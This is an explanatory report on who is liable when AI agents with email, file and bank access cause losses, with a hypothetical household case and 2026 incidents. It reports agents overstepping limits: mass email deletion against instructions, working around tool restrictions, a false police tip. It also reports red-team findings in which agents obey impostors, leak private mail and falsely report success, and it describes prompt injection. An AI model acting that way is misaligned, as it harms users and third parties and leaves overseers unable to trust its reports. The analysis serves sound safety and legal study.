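# AI Agents with Access to Email, Files and Bank Accounts: Who Is Responsible for What They Do

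## Agents that act in a person's accounts, and the parties behind them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a mailbox, a file store or a payment service. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent can send the email, move the file or pay the bill itself. In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI each launched one for consumers. When such an agent loses somebody's money, the cost may fall on the company that built it, the business that deployed it, the person who used it, the bank, or someone who never dealt with any of them.

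Here "agent" always means the software, though lawyers have long used the word for a person who acts on another's behalf, such as an estate agent.

### From one instruction to a chain of actions

A chatbot can help a person word a reply to an email, but an agent can in theory handle the whole exchange. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that an agent could receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the answer without anyone's involvement.

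An agent that acts in a person's accounts relies on a model, agent software, tools and a connected service. The model is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and can, by itself, only produce more text. The agent software turns that text into action. It keeps the user's goal and a log of what has happened so far, sends both to the model, and checks the reply for tool requests. A tool is usually a small, ordinary program with one job, such as searching a mailbox or starting a payment. The connected service is the bank, email host, file store or shop that the agent logs into or deals with for the user, and its computers change the balance or send the message.

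Suppose a user tells an agent to "pay the electricity bill" without specifying the steps, the payee or the amount. The agent software passes the instruction to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox for the supplier's name, and the software runs the search and returns the results. The model then outputs a request to open the newest attachment, followed by a request to the payment tool with a payee, an amount and a reference number. The bank receives the order and carries it out. Its confirmation goes back to the model, which either ends the task or starts another step.

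An article in Solicitors Journal describes the same mixture of a language model, which breaks a goal into smaller tasks and adjusts after each result, and deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input. The difference matters when tracing a loss, because a payment tool that sends $1,500 on request has worked correctly even if the model should not have sent the request. The user's order and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, so the model can treat a sentence planted in the email as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

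### What opens the account, and how far

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to let it sign in with the user's own password. The agent then looks to the service much like the customer, and it can do nearly everything the customer could. To be sure of shutting it out, the user has to change the password. Newer products protect the password. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a store that lets Meta's assistant use a login without seeing it, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents can now sign in to websites through ChatGPT's password manager. These measures make it harder for the agent to leak the password, but they do not limit what it can do once it has signed in.

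A revocable token is a better way to give an agent access than a password. The connected service issues the token, typically after the user signs in and clicks "Allow", and the token carries a list of permissions. One token might allow reading mail, another reading and sending. The user can cancel a token without changing the password. How much protection it gives depends on the permissions granted. Security Arsenal, a security vendor writing from its own casework, complains that agents ask for broad permissions in order to be useful and that users just click "Allow".

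An agent that runs on the user's own computer may not need a key for much of what it does, because the mail program and the folders are already open. It can therefore be unclear what the user has given it access to. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports on the Mac version of Meta's assistant, including the case of Jason Aten, a magazine editor. The assistant asked Aten about a conversation in the Messages app, which he says he had not given it access to. It said it had seen the notification previews.

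However an agent gets access to an account, the largest practical difference is between being able only to read and being able also to send, delete or pay. An agent with read-only access to a bank account can give bad advice or leak what it has read, but it cannot move money out of it. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send from it. Some products already separate the two permissions, and others leave that to whoever installs them.

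### Products of 2026

OpenClaw leaves the most to its user. It is open-source, so anyone may read and change the code, and it runs on the user's own machine. According to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, OpenClaw began as a project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, spread among programmers in late January 2026, changed its name twice within a week and later passed to an open-source foundation. The user gives it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Slack. It can read email, manage calendars and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can, among other things, delete files.

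ChatGPT has two separate features that concern money. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one of them, a connection to the user's financial accounts. Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps, carries the data. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot read full account numbers or change anything in the account. The user can disconnect at any time, and OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States have had this feature since June.

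The other is ChatGPT Wallet, which does spend money. It works with dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. In one household job described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Wallet is still limited to American subscribers, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). Keverenge adds that dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a dot could write to people from an account that is not the user's.

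Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes how a Wallet purchase works. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so that neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card's details. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to the agent entirely, within limits on amount, category or period. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks they should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

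Meta's Muse, available to adults in the United States, can open a browser, fill in forms, send email, book travel and negotiate. The user decides which apps it can access and whether it can send email or only read it. Meta says it checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. It can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that generates a single-use card number. On a Mac, it can also act on files, messages, calendar, notes and mail.

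Wallet and Link both pay by card, so neither gives an agent free use of a current account, and ChatGPT's bank connection cannot make payments. But a browser and a stored login could be enough for an agent to get into online banking. According to Vogel, large financial institutions reported in October 2026 that personal agents were working inside customers' online accounts, and the heads of JPMorgan Chase and Schwab both said they would keep unapproved agents out.

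### The parties

The model developer is the company that trains the AI model an agent runs on. The agent provider is the company or project that builds the agent around a model and supplies it. Often one company does both, and "developers" covers both roles. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the model on which dots launched, and also supplies the dots and the wallet they pay with. Meta built Muse on its own model, Muse Spark, and owns WhatsApp, one of the places where people give Muse instructions. OpenClaw is a volunteer project with no model of its own, so whoever installs it connects one from elsewhere. If something goes wrong, the developers are the volunteer project and a model company that may never have heard of the task.

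The user is the person who gives the agent its instructions and access. In this report, the user is a private person unless the text says otherwise. A deployer is a business or public body that uses an agent under its own authority, such as a shop whose agent answers customers. EU law has its own definition of "deployer".

Connected services can refuse to deal with agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. A connected service may also be a deployer, with an agent of its own. Wagman imagines a user's agent booking a family holiday and accepting a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags without notice. Companies between the agent and the bank, such as Plaid and Stripe, also count as connected services.

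A third party is anyone who is affected by what the agent does and has no agreement with its provider. This could be someone who receives a mistaken email or someone whose details were in the user's files.

According to the article in Solicitors Journal, in most legal systems only a human being, a company or another legally recognised body can own property or pay damages. The agent is therefore not on this list, and anyone making a claim has to bring it against one of the parties above.

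### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the summer of 2026, the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant named Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee that he had never approved. Vogel takes this case from a report in *Forbes*.

Many things were responsible for the loss in the sense of causing it, including the booking, Yeh's request and the restaurant's cancellation policy. Looking only at causes is rarely enough to identify one responsible party.

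Blame is narrower, because someone is to blame only if they behaved worse than they should have. If Instinct's maker knew that the assistant tended to book when people asked it only to look, and released it anyway, the maker is to blame. If nobody could reasonably have known about this tendency, perhaps nobody is to blame.

A duty to prevent a loss exists before anything goes wrong. For example, the agent's maker might have had a duty to add a confirmation step before every booking. A party that properly carries out such a duty is not to blame if a loss still happens.

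Liability is a legal duty to make good a loss. It often follows blame, but a bank may have to refund a customer after a theft that the bank did nothing to cause. The person who first bears a loss is also not always the one liable for it. Yeh faced the fee, but that does not settle whether somebody else owed him $200.

Official statements about AI often use "accountable", which makes the senses even harder to tell apart. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, a banking regulator, has told bank boards that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". That gives the boards a duty to their regulator. As the article in Solicitors Journal points out, this duty may help determine who compensates a customer, but it doesn't settle the question.

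### The household case

Maya, a private individual, lets an assistant use her mailbox, her files and her current account (a checking account, to Americans). She tells it to pay the household bills and to ask her before paying more than $2,000. She may have handed over her bank password or approved a token, and she may live in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. The law may differ between these cases, even though the events are the same.

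- Version A: the assistant pays a genuine $1,500 bill twice. Each payment is below the $2,000 limit, so it does not ask.
- Version B: an email reaches Maya's mailbox with an instruction planted in it. The assistant follows the instruction, pays a fraudster $1,900 and forwards medical papers belonging to Maya's sister, who has no agreement with the assistant's provider.
- Version C: the assistant pays $4,800 without asking.
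- Version D: Maya has switched approvals off and told the assistant to clear space. It deletes her family photographs.

The switch in version D exists in real products. Nous Research's documentation for its open-source Hermes agent lists three settings for commands that might do damage. The default, "smart", has a second model assess the risk, let harmless commands through, refuse dangerous ones and refer doubtful ones to the user. The "manual" setting prompts the user for every dangerous command. The "off" setting runs commands without a prompt, although a declared spending limit still triggers one. The documentation warns users to choose "off" only in trusted environments.

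## How losses happen when one agent can reach email, files and money

The four versions of the household case go wrong for different reasons. In version A, the assistant misreads Maya's instruction. In version B, it follows an instruction that a stranger planted in an email. In version C, it ignores the limit Maya set. In version D, it does roughly what she told it to do, but the instruction was vague and a setting was risky. Each cause has its own remedies, and often a different party could have applied them. Some of the real incidents below have two causes.

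### Misread instructions

Most people would take "Pay the household bills" to mean paying each bill once. A language model will usually take it that way too, but it has to work out from the text it is given whether a bill has already been paid. Suppose the electricity company sends a bill on the 3rd and a reminder on the 17th, with the same amount and a new subject line. If the software no longer shows the model its log of the first payment, the reminder looks like a new bill, and the assistant pays another $1,500. Every tool has worked correctly, and the bank has received two properly submitted payments to a company that Maya pays regularly.

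Jason Yeh's $200 cancellation fee arose in a similar way: he asked for open tables, and the assistant booked one. A spending limit caps the loss but does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because each payment in version A is below $2,000 and passes. Software without an AI model could catch the second payment by comparing its payee, amount and reference number with those of earlier payments.

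### Ignored limits

In version C, the assistant pays $4,800 although Maya told it to ask before paying more than $2,000. This can happen when the limit is only written in her instructions, which the model usually follows but sometimes doesn't. A payment tool that enforced the limit would block the order whatever the model requested.

An instruction such as "ask me first" can also disappear during a long task. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at a time, called its context window. When the task fills the window, the agent software replaces the older text with a shorter summary, a step called context compaction. If the summary omits the instruction, the model no longer has it.

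Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, suspects that this happened to her in February 2026. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when Yue connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She noticed as it happened but could not stop the agent from her phone, and had to run to the Mac mini in her home that the agent was using.

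Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. The OECD incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), gives "hundreds", while Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford told an industry congress that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Reports of Yue's own posts give 200, which is probably the safest figure. The cause is less certain. Yue thought the size of her main inbox had triggered compaction, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand and might have missed one. An ordinary user has little chance of proving why an agent ignored them if a specialist could not be sure why hers did.

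Sometimes a model gets around a limit that is still in place. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes Claude obtaining data that a token or a fee was supposed to protect. In other cases, Claude used link shorteners to get past restrictions in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains as working around a restriction when the task can't be completed as given. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

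Moving a limit from the instructions into a tool is not always enough, since the link-shortening cases involved a restriction in software. A payment tool that refuses anything above $2,000 would still let an agent pay $4,800 in three instalments of $1,600, unless the tool also limited the daily total.

### Prompt injection

Version B begins with an email that anyone could have sent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) call prompt injection a structural feature of agents built on language models, because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. They think better engineering cannot simply remove the weakness. Training can still make successful attacks much rarer, and developers publish figures on how often attacks succeed.

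Some of these figures appear in system cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, cites the card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. On coding tasks, attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario, and the attacker could change tactics in response to what the model did. Anthropic also reported that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

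Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the safeguards it adds in production, so a finished product may do better than the model alone.

A rate of 0.41% is low for a single attack, but email is cheap to send. If a fraudster sent a planted instruction to 10,000 mailboxes that agents read, and the same rate applied, about 41 agents would follow it. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured the rate on coding tasks, and someone sending bulk email can't adapt to each agent's response as the testers could. The rate also depends on the model, and an OpenClaw user may connect a weaker one that is much easier to fool.

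### Careless instructions and settings

In version D, Maya tells the assistant to "clear space" without saying which files she can spare. She has also switched off approvals, so nothing stops the assistant from deleting the photographs once it has chosen them, and its bad guess becomes a permanent loss. The fault is not all Maya's, because the assistant also misread her request. A sensible helper would start with temporary files and duplicates.

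Professionals leave gaps in their instructions too. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from buying anything, opening accounts, logging in, giving out personal details or making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions" in general. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Claude filled in and submitted the form as a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description.

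One could equally call this an ignored limit, since a false witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive. Nobody lost money, but a false tip entered the investigation's records.

The tip to the police landed in spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, after another nine days. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

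Yue saw her emails disappearing and could at least run to the computer. The Philadelphia police had no agent of their own, no reason to expect one, and no access to the log that showed where the tip came from. Third parties will often be in this position. Maya's sister, for example, may not learn for months that a fraudster has her medical papers.

### Why combined access adds to the risk

A planted email might fool an agent that can only read Maya's mail into giving her a bad summary. The same email can't reach an agent that can only make payments and never sees her mail. But if one agent can do both, a stranger's email can cause a payment. If that agent can also open her files, the same email can make it send her sister's medical papers to the fraudster.

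An agent is dangerous when it combines three abilities: reading messages from people the user has no reason to trust, seeing private data, and taking actions such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. In 2025 Meta published a guideline called the Rule of Two, under which an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of these abilities. Shapira and colleagues cite the rule as an acknowledgement that nobody can yet make a model reliably distinguish real instructions from planted ones. Maya's assistant has all three abilities, as does almost any assistant meant to handle household bills by itself.

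A loss can happen without an attacker. The assistant can reach both Maya's files and her bank account, so it might take the plumber's former account number from an old invoice and send this month's payment there.

The number of ways a fault in one service can cause a loss in another grows faster than the number of connected services. With n services there are n(n − 1) such routes, so email, files and a bank account have 6, and ten services have 90. Many of these routes will be harmless, but a user who clicks "Allow" for a tenth service is unlikely to be thinking about the other nine. A mailbox adds more risk than most services because shops and banks often send password-reset links and security codes to it. An agent with access to the mailbox may therefore be able to get into accounts the user never connected.

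Each connected service handles only its own step. In version B, the email host delivers an ordinary-looking message, the file store accepts a valid token and opens a document, and the bank receives an order for $1,900 through Maya's usual access. None of them has enough information to link the email to the payment. The agent's log may be the only record that connects the steps, which is one reason keeping logs matters so much in a later dispute.

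### Six agents and twenty testers

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, describes in detail what agents do with this sort of access. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own rented virtual machine, separate from anyone's personal computer. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, file storage and the chat service Discord, where their owners and other people could message them. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions.

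For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. In the study, an agent's "owner" is the person who set it up and controlled it, roughly the user in the household case. The agents had no bank accounts, so the results apply directly to email and files, but only by analogy to money.

A tester who did not own the agent Ash claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox for a fictional man whose emails contained a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number but handed over everything when asked for the whole email. In version B, an assistant that would refuse to answer a question about the sister's health could still give away her medical papers in a similar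 way.

In the most instructive case, a tester emailed Ash a made-up password and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and under pressure it proposed resetting its whole email set-up. The tester confirmed, and Ash wiped the set-up. Ash's owner, who had known nothing about this, had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the password was gone, but the email was still on the mail company's server.

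Ash asked for approval before doing something destructive, but it asked the wrong person. An approval step protects the user only if the request reaches the user and nobody else can answer it. The false report of success is also worrying, because Maya would normally rely on her assistant to tell her what it had done.

Other failures used up storage and computing time, which the owner would ordinarily pay for. About ten emails with large attachments filled one owner's mail server, and the agent did not warn him. A tester told the agents Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text by which model companies usually charge. Agents also answered simple requests by starting background programs that had no end point.

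The agents often treated whoever was writing to them as their owner. Their instructions named an owner, but Doug and Mira carried out most requests from other people unless something looked obviously harmful. When a tester took the name of Ash's owner in an existing chat, Ash noticed that the account was different and refused. The tester then opened a new private chat under the same name. With no record there of the earlier chat, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the tester administrative access.

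Another tester persuaded Ash to adopt a shared set of rules and later changed them. Ash followed the new version, removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down. In an experiment after the two weeks, a tester posing as the owner had Ash email a serious accusation against a named person to all its contacts. The victim would be a third party with no connection to the agent.

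Some attacks failed. In one series of tests, an agent refused to follow instructions hidden in encoded text, in an image and in fake system settings. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and the agent Jarvis would not alter stored messages directly. The agents Doug and Mira rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the Discord account the impostor supposedly controlled.

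Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not try to measure how often. Their testers were looking for weaknesses, the permissions were unusually broad, and OpenClaw was still at an early stage. Newer models resist planted instructions better, according to their system cards. It is less clear how much that helps with the mistakes about ownership. The person who fooled Ash in the private chat needed only a borrowed name, and Maya cannot learn from a low success rate for attacks on coding tasks whether her assistant can recognise her.

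### Who could have prevented what

After describing how Ash wiped its email set-up, Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault. They list the tester who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that trained the model, but leave the question open. It is easier to say what each party could have done beforehand, which also helps in assigning liability because one long-standing approach places a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

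The table applies this to Maya. Developers could have done something about all four causes. Maya could most easily have prevented the loss of her photographs, either by keeping a backup or by leaving approvals on. She could have done least about the planted email without giving up part of what the assistant is for. Her sister could have done nothing. Where a business deploys the agent, many of the steps in the user's column fall to the business.

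| Cause | Developers | User | Connected services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions (version A: bill paid twice) | Compare each payment with earlier ones and ask about repeats | Name the payees and check the list of payments | The bank warns of a second identical payment; the supplier marks reminders clearly |
| Ignored limits (version C: $4,800 paid without asking) | Enforce the limit in the payment tool, including a daily total, and provide a stop button that works from a phone | Set a limit at the bank or use a card with a cap | The bank offers separate, lower limits for agents and refuses orders above them |
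| Prompt injection (version B: $1,900 and medical papers sent to a fraudster) | Train and test the model against planted text; require the user's approval for new payees and for sending private files | Withhold one of the three abilities, for example by keeping the assistant away from private files | The email host filters suspicious messages; the bank delays or checks a first payment to a new payee |
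| Careless instructions or settings (version D: photographs deleted) | Leave approvals on by default, explain the risk of switching them off, and move files to a recoverable bin | Keep approvals on, say which folders to clear, and keep a backup | The file store keeps deleted files for some weeks and warns of mass deletion |

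## What makes a party responsible for an agent's act

People commonly give five reasons for holding a party responsible for a loss: the party could have prevented it, controlled the act, could have foreseen the loss, benefited from the activity, or accepted the risk. In an ordinary accident, all five tend to apply to the same person. A driver who reverses into a parked car could have looked behind, was steering, knew the car could hit something, was driving for their own purposes, and accepted the risk of driving. With Maya's assistant, the five reasons often apply to different parties.

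### Five grounds, tested on Maya

A party has control over an act if it can decide whether the act happens, or stop it once it has begun. Maya decides what the assistant can access and what she asks it to do, but she doesn't choose the individual steps. The agent provider decides which requests the payment tool will carry out, and the bank can refuse an order. In version C, Maya used her control by setting a $2,000 limit, but the provider's software did not enforce it, so the provider had more control over the $4,800 payment than she did. In version D, she had a working switch and turned it off.

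A loss is foreseeable if a sensible person in the party's position would expect losses of that kind, even without knowing when one will happen. Developers publish figures on how often planted instructions succeed, so they foresee version B. Maya may never have heard of prompt injection, but she needs no technical knowledge to see that an assistant clearing space without her approval might delete something she wants to keep.

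The argument from benefit is that whoever gains from a risky activity should also pay for its losses. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, worry about an owner who profits from an agent and then escapes liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw its decisions, while third parties bear the risk. The argument gives a strong reason not to make Maya's sister bear a loss, because she gains nothing from the assistant. It is less useful for dividing a loss between Maya and the provider, because both gain.

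A person who consents to a risk has a weaker complaint when the risk comes true. Burgess (2026) relies heavily on consent in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. The paper starts from Promise Theory, an account of how independent parts of a system cooperate, in which whoever receives a service is responsible for choosing to accept it. The user at the end of the chain therefore has the final responsibility for using the service. According to Burgess, users who accept the terms of service become responsible for using it safely, except where there are serious bugs.

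Burgess admits that people often agree to such terms with "only half a thought". This weakens the argument, because people can accept only risks they know about. Maya clicked "Allow" to get her bills paid, and it is a stretch to say that she also agreed to let a stranger's email trigger a transfer of her money. Her sister didn't agree to anything. Burgess's principle doesn't always favour the provider either. The agent software receives the model's requests and can reject them, so Burgess holds it responsible for acting on a bad request, as a stand-in for its designer's intentions.

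The test of cheap prevention compares what each party would have had to spend to prevent the harm. In version A, the provider could write one piece of software that catches repeated payments for all its users, whereas Maya would have to check her payments every month.

The grounds conflict most in version B. The fraudster is plainly to blame but has probably disappeared with the money. Of the others, the provider and the bank could have stopped the payment, and the developers were best placed to foresee it. Maya and the provider both benefit from the assistant, but only Maya might have consented to the risk. Which ground should count most depends on the purpose of assigning responsibility. Control and foreseeability are mainly reasons to blame someone. Benefiting from the assistant, or being able to prevent the harm easily, can justify making a party pay even if it did nothing wrong. Consent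 is mostly a defence against a claim by the person who gave it.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when a machine acts unpredictably, nobody may be to blame. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*, starting from how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. If a candle burns down a house while its owner is using it normally, the owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode and the owner could not control one that did.

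Machines that learn are harder to place. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable financial cost. The argument that nobody is responsible goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an act only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
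2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
4. The machine cannot take the blame or pay damages.
5. Society must therefore stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their acts.

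*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, on the grounds that no user, developer, deployer or third party fully controls what an agent does.

The second premise needs adjusting for Maya's assistant. The developer normally finishes training the model before release, so the model does not learn on the job as the lift does, although the agent software may keep notes from earlier tasks. The assistant's behaviour is still hard to predict because the text it reads varies so much. Nobody could have known that a particular reminder from the electricity company would lead to a second payment.

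The first premise is more doubtful, at least if it requires complete control. People hold employers responsible for some of what their staff do, and dog owners for some of what their dogs do, even though neither has complete control.

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, use the example of a driver with epilepsy to argue that people can be responsible for harm they could not prevent when it happened. The driver has a seizure, loses control of the car and injures a cyclist. Most people would still hold the driver responsible, because they knew about the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a party can be to blame for an agent's act because of an earlier choice. The model developer chose to release the model, the agent provider chose to let it make payments, and Maya chose to connect her bank account. Each of them could weigh the risks before choosing,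 even if none could predict the particular mistake.

Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he accepts that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning but calls that "a different point". It is hardly different for someone who has lost money, because their claim against the provider would be that it sold the agent without a proper warning.

Lauwaert and Oimann also call the user the most obvious culprit, which is less convincing for a household. Their examples are a military commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. They say that a user who doesn't know what can go wrong ought to have found out. That is fair to expect of a commander, but Maya could read everything that came with her assistant and still not understand how it could end up following instructions in an email. The epileptic driver knew about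 the danger in advance, but in version B it is the developers who know.

Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on how specifically it is described. Few people would have predicted Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, but Anthropic's instructions prohibited destructive submissions, which shows that it had foreseen them in general. Payments to the wrong person, leaked papers and deleted files are well-known kinds of failure, so a gap is unlikely in any version of the household case.

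A more likely difficulty is that too many people are partly responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to say how much blame each deserved. The people responsible can also be hard to find. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its server and keeps running after its owner dies.

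Even if no one were to blame for an agent's act, the victim wouldn't have to bear the loss. Matthias points out that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

### Is Maya in a moral crumple zone?

People can also be blamed for failures they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator is blamed when a largely automated system fails, and this protects the technology's reputation.

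One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their recent careers monitoring it. One of them raised the nose of the plane when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

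The pilots did make mistakes, as did most people in Elish's cases, but it is unfair to treat the last mistake as the whole explanation. The person who made the last mistake isn't always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and people blamed its software and manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already found the fault. Elish writes about how the public, mainly in America, assigns blame, and doesn't address legal liability.

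In version A, Maya is in a moral crumple zone if people tell her that she should have been watching, because the assistant was supposed to make that unnecessary. The same is true in version C, where the software ignored the one control she had used. In version D, some of the blame is fairly hers, because she could easily have kept approvals on.

The worst case may be a variation on version B in which the assistant does ask for approval. Suppose it shows Maya a plumber's name and $1,900, and she taps "Approve". The record now contains her consent, but the screen did not show that the account number came from a stranger's email, so the approval step gave her the final decision without the information she needed to make it.

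*Don't blame me* (2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects how responsible they feel. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten emergencies while an AI system narrowed their options to six, four, two or one. Those left with a single option felt less responsible if the drone crashed, but their judgements of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change. Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, but a user who feels that tapping "Approve" is a formality will probably check less carefully.

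Other evidence suggests that the public might not blame Maya very much. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, some participants read a version in which the user had ordered the hacking, and they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, the ratings for the user fell and those for the AI hardly changed.

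People may react differently to a bill paid twice than to hacking, which is a serious crime. But if they do blame the software, that doesn't help Maya, because software can't refund her. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses "moral crumple zone" for this opposite danger, in which blame shifts to an agent that cannot bear it. It proposes placing all responsibility on the humans who configure how the agent operates. That leaves open how to divide responsibility between the provider, which configured the payment tool, and Maya, who configured the spending limit and the approvals.

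In practice, Maya bears the loss unless she can show that somebody else should, because the money has left her account.

### The cheapest way to prevent the loss

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This often means placing a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and nobody has to prove that it behaved badly.

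The Hand formula is a similar comparison, but courts use it to decide whether someone was careless. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a tug's crew did a bad job of rearranging the mooring lines of a barge, the *Anna C*. The barge broke loose and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours.

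Hand wrote that a precaution is owed if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. A precaution that removes only part of the risk should cost less than the part it removes.

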